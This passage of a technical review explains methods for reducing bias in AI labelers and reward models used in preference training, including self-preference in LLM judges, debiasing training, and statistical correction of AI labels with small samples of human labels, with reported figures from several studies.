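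Dropping answers that labelers disagree about can also remove useful warnings. If one labeler notices dangerous medical advice and the other misses it, the answer is dropped from training. Liu, Shi and Sun describe a more cautious approach for reward models, which subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from the score. If two reward models rate an answer 6 and 8, and the penalty is their standard deviation, the answer gets the average minus the penalty, 7 − 1 = 6, and ranks below one that both rate 6.5. This discourages the student from writing answers that only one model rates highly, but it does nothing about an error that both models make.

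### Training a labeler against known biases

Retraining can reduce a bias that every available labeler shares, as long as someone has identified it. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists twelve biases, including preferences for length, confident wording, citations, flattery and attractive formatting. The list does not include a preference for the labeler's own writing or a stance on a moral or political question.

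They measure each bias by adding the feature to answers from a human-labeled dataset, and they count only pairs that the labeler judged correctly before the change. In one example, the first answer correctly says that 0.9 is greater than 0.11, while the second says the opposite and cites an invented reference work. If the labeler switches to the second answer once the citation is added, the citation probably caused the error, rather than poor arithmetic.

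The researchers write rejected answers that carry one of these features and train the labeler to choose the other answer. They report that this reduces the biases while "largely preserving" the labeler's general ability, which implies that it loses some accuracy. The training could also overcorrect. If citations appear mostly in rejected answers, the labeler could learn to mark down citations that are real and useful.

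*FairJudge* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-VL-8B in three stages. SFT taught it to follow a rubric, DPO taught it to ignore changes in order, length and formatting, and GRPO rewarded it for giving consistent verdicts whether it scored answers or compared them. Its agreement with human labels on the PandaLM test rose from 69.6 to 76.8 percent. The version without DPO, the stage aimed at bias, reached 75.7 percent, so that stage added only about one point.

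Both studies tested labelers, not students, and an agreement rate doesn't show which way the remaining errors lean.

### Hiding who wrote an answer

A labeler that can't recognize its own answer should find it harder to favor that answer. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tested this with multiple-choice questions about long passages. Models chose an option and explained why, then judged pairs of answers. Each pair included the model's own answer, and exactly one of the two answers was correct. In the test condition, another model had replaced two words of the labeler's own answer with synonyms.

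The table shows four of the nine labelers. The middle columns give the percentage of pairs in which the labeler chose the correct answer when its own answer was wrong. The last column gives the change in accuracy, in points, when pairs in which its own answer was right are included.

| Labeler | Original wording | Two synonyms | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 26.8 | 33.5 | −0.26 |
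| Kimi K2 | 28.8 | 32.2 | +2.34 |
| GPT-oss-20B | 28.3 | 31.4 | +2.33 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6 | 63.9 | +0.05 |

Overall accuracy rose for six of the nine labelers and fell most for DeepSeek-V3, by 2.8 points. Human annotators saw no difference in quality between the original and altered answers. The synonyms affected labelers much more when they judged their own answers than when they judged other models'. But the remedy is weak, since three of the four labelers in the table still chose their own wrong answer about two times in three.

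Mahbub and Feng tried a stronger disguise, having the labeler paraphrase the other model's answer so that both would sound like its own writing, but self-preference increased. They conclude that the labeler, with no difference in style to go by, chose the answer it agreed with. Hiding the author can't fix this, because a model that judges a wrong answer to be right will tend to prefer it whoever wrote it.

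Some of these labelers may have had little self-preference in the first place. Roytburg and colleagues repeated the basic setup with their control and found that Llama 4 Scout favored its own wrong answers over other models' by 6.5 points. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B rated their own wrong answers lower than other models', by 6.5 and 7.6 points respectively. Contrary to earlier claims, the researchers also found little evidence that having the labeler reason step by step reduces the bias.

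None of these tests involved training a student on the disguised pairs. If a developer knows which answers the labeler wrote, a simpler option is to have a different model judge them, as Mahbub and Feng recommend for evaluation.

### Judging one quality at a time

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, changed the question put to the judge rather than the answers being judged. They first selected pairs of answers of equal quality, defined as average scores from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro that differed by at most 0.25 on a ten-point scale. For each of 20 models, they measured how often it chose its own answer in both orders, then subtracted how often it chose a designated answer when both came from other models. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer 74.1 percent of the time against a baseline of 43.4 percent, a self-preference of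 30.7 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored −22.9. Eight models favored their own answers, and nine leaned against them.

The subtraction doesn't seem to remove general tastes in style, although the team says it does. Either of the two outside answers can be the designated one, so the baseline is about half the rate at which the labeler keeps its choice when the order changes. A labeler that likes lists and also writes lists would still appear to favor itself. That preference would matter for training as much as one with any other cause.

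The proposed remedy has the labeler pick the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then prefers the answer that wins on most of them. Among the models with a strong bias, this reduced the bias by 31.5 percent on average. A reduction of that size would take LongCat from 30.7 points to about 21. The team reports that the labelers could still recognize the better answer when the gap in quality was at least 2.5 points, but such pairs are easy to judge, and any loss of accuracy would matter more on close pairs. This study, too, did not test models trained on the labels.

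### Sending some pairs to people

Human labels can correct biases that nobody has listed, but they are expensive, so developers have to choose where to use them. Liu, Shi and Sun describe methods that pick the pairs from which a reward model would learn most. In the Bradley-Terry model, the information in a label is proportional to

p(1 − p) × (difference between the answers' features)²,

where p is the predicted probability that one answer wins. When p is 0.5, the first factor is 0.25. When p is 0.95, it is 0.0475, so a human label on an undecided pair is worth about five labels on pairs that look settled, if the answers differ equally in their features.

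This rule finds doubtful cases but not confident mistakes. If developers use an AI labeler's own probabilities for p, and it assigns a 95 percent probability to a padded answer being better, people will seldom see the pair. The hard cases are also unrepresentative, so developers need a random sample to measure directly how biased the labeler is on the rest.

### Correcting many AI labels with a few human ones

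With a random sample that has both kinds of label, the correction is simple:

corrected rate = AI rate on all pairs − (AI rate on the sample − human rate on the sample).

Suppose an AI labels 10,000 pairs and prefers the longer answer in 70 percent of them. People also label a random 500 of these pairs. On those 500, the AI prefers the longer answer 71 percent of the time and people prefer it 56 percent of the time. The corrected rate is 70 − (71 − 56), or 55 percent. This is an estimate of how often people would have chosen the longer answer, including any bias they have toward length.

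How many human labels this saves depends on how often the AI and people disagree. The 500 human labels alone would give an estimate with a standard error of 2.2 points. If the AI and people disagree on 25 percent of pairs, the corrected estimate is only as precise as one from about 520 human labels. If they disagree on only 15 percent, the lowest rate possible with a 15-point gap between them, the standard error falls to 1.7 points, which would otherwise take about 900 human labels.

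Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, apply the same correction to the DPO loss. They calculate the loss with AI labels, then subtract the difference between the AI-label loss and the human-label loss on the sample. If different models wrote the answers in the sample and the larger set, they also reweight the sample to resemble the larger set.

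They trained students with trusted labels on 20 percent of the pairs. In most of their tests, the "AI" labels were human labels with 40 percent flipped at random. In a more realistic test, Qwen3-1.7B was the labeler and the larger Qwen3-30B stood in for people. The table gives the percentage of answers that an evaluator preferred to a reference answer.

| Task and labeler | Mixed labels, uncorrected | Corrected | All labels trusted |
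|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, random flips | 65.0 | 78.8 | 80.4 |
| Dialogue, random flips | 55.3 | 67.1 | 68.0 |
| Dialogue, Qwen3-1.7B | 72.3 | 79.1 | 83.7 |

The correction recovered most of the loss with random flips and about 60 percent of the loss with the real labeler. But the comparison doesn't include a student trained on the trusted 20 percent alone, so it can't show whether the AI labels contributed anything. Random flips are also noise rather than bias, so only the last row tests a labeler that could leave a mark. In that test, Qwen3-30B was also the evaluator.

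### Accepting some bias to reduce noise

Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, include the missing comparison. They also question whether removing all the bias is the right aim, since a correction based on few human labels is noisy. Their method mixes the updates that the labels call for:

update = a × (human labels on the sample) + (1 − a − b) × (AI labels on the sample) + b × (AI labels on the other pairs).

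With a = 1, the labeler's bias averages out. With a smaller a, a share of 1 − a remains, but the update is less noisy. When AI labels are plentiful, the setting with the lowest total error is

a = B² / (B² + S/n),

where B is the size of the labeler's bias, n is the number of human labels in the training batch, and S is the part of the noise in a human label that the AI label can't predict. If B² is a sixteenth of S, a batch with 16 human labels gives a = 0.5, which leaves half of the labeler's bias in place. With 64 human labels, a rises to 0.8. The fewer human labels there are, the more of the labeler's mark the method deliberately keeps.

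One experiment trained reward models on about 78,000 pairs from the Skywork project. Humans labeled 5 percent of the pairs, or about 3,900, and smaller reward models labeled the rest. The figures are percentages of test pairs, and the last four columns show how often each new reward model matched the human choice.

| Labeler | Labeler's agreement with people | Human labels only | Mixed, uncorrected | Correction with a = 1 | Adjustable a |
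|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 82 | 66 | 71 | 72 | 76 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 74 | 66 | 68 | 71 | 78 |
| GPT-2 Large | 66 | 66 | 64 | 70 | 73 |
| Untrained scorer | 50 | 66 | 55 | 66 | 71 |

The adjustable method did best with every labeler. In the last row, however, adding labels from an untrained scorer raised accuracy from 66 to 71 percent, even though those labels contain no information about what people prefer. Something other than the labels must explain that gain, perhaps a smoothing effect on training or chance, and it may also explain part of the other gains. In the first row, the labeler agreed with people more often than any of the reward models that learned from it. The team trained only the final scoring layer of each reward model, which may have limited what the models could learn.

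Frankel and colleagues also trained a student, Llama-3.2-3B, with DPO on UltraFeedback. With trusted labels on 5 percent of about 60,000 pairs, it ranked 72 percent of test pairs correctly, compared with 64 percent for a student trained on those roughly 3,000 labels alone and 68 percent for one trained on 18,000 trusted labels alone. The method greatly reduced the number of trusted labels needed, but those labels came from GPT-4, and the simulated labeler's only fault was a random error in 10 percent of its labels. The experiment shows that a few good labels can make many noisy ones more useful, but it doesn't test whether they can remove a labeler's systematic tastes from the student.

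In principle, the full correction can address biases that nobody has identified, unlike training a labeler against a list of biases. But the human sample must still contain enough pairs in which the bias shows. If one pair in 500 concerns immigration, 3,000 human labels cover about six such pairs, too few to tell a politically slanted labeler from a neutral one.
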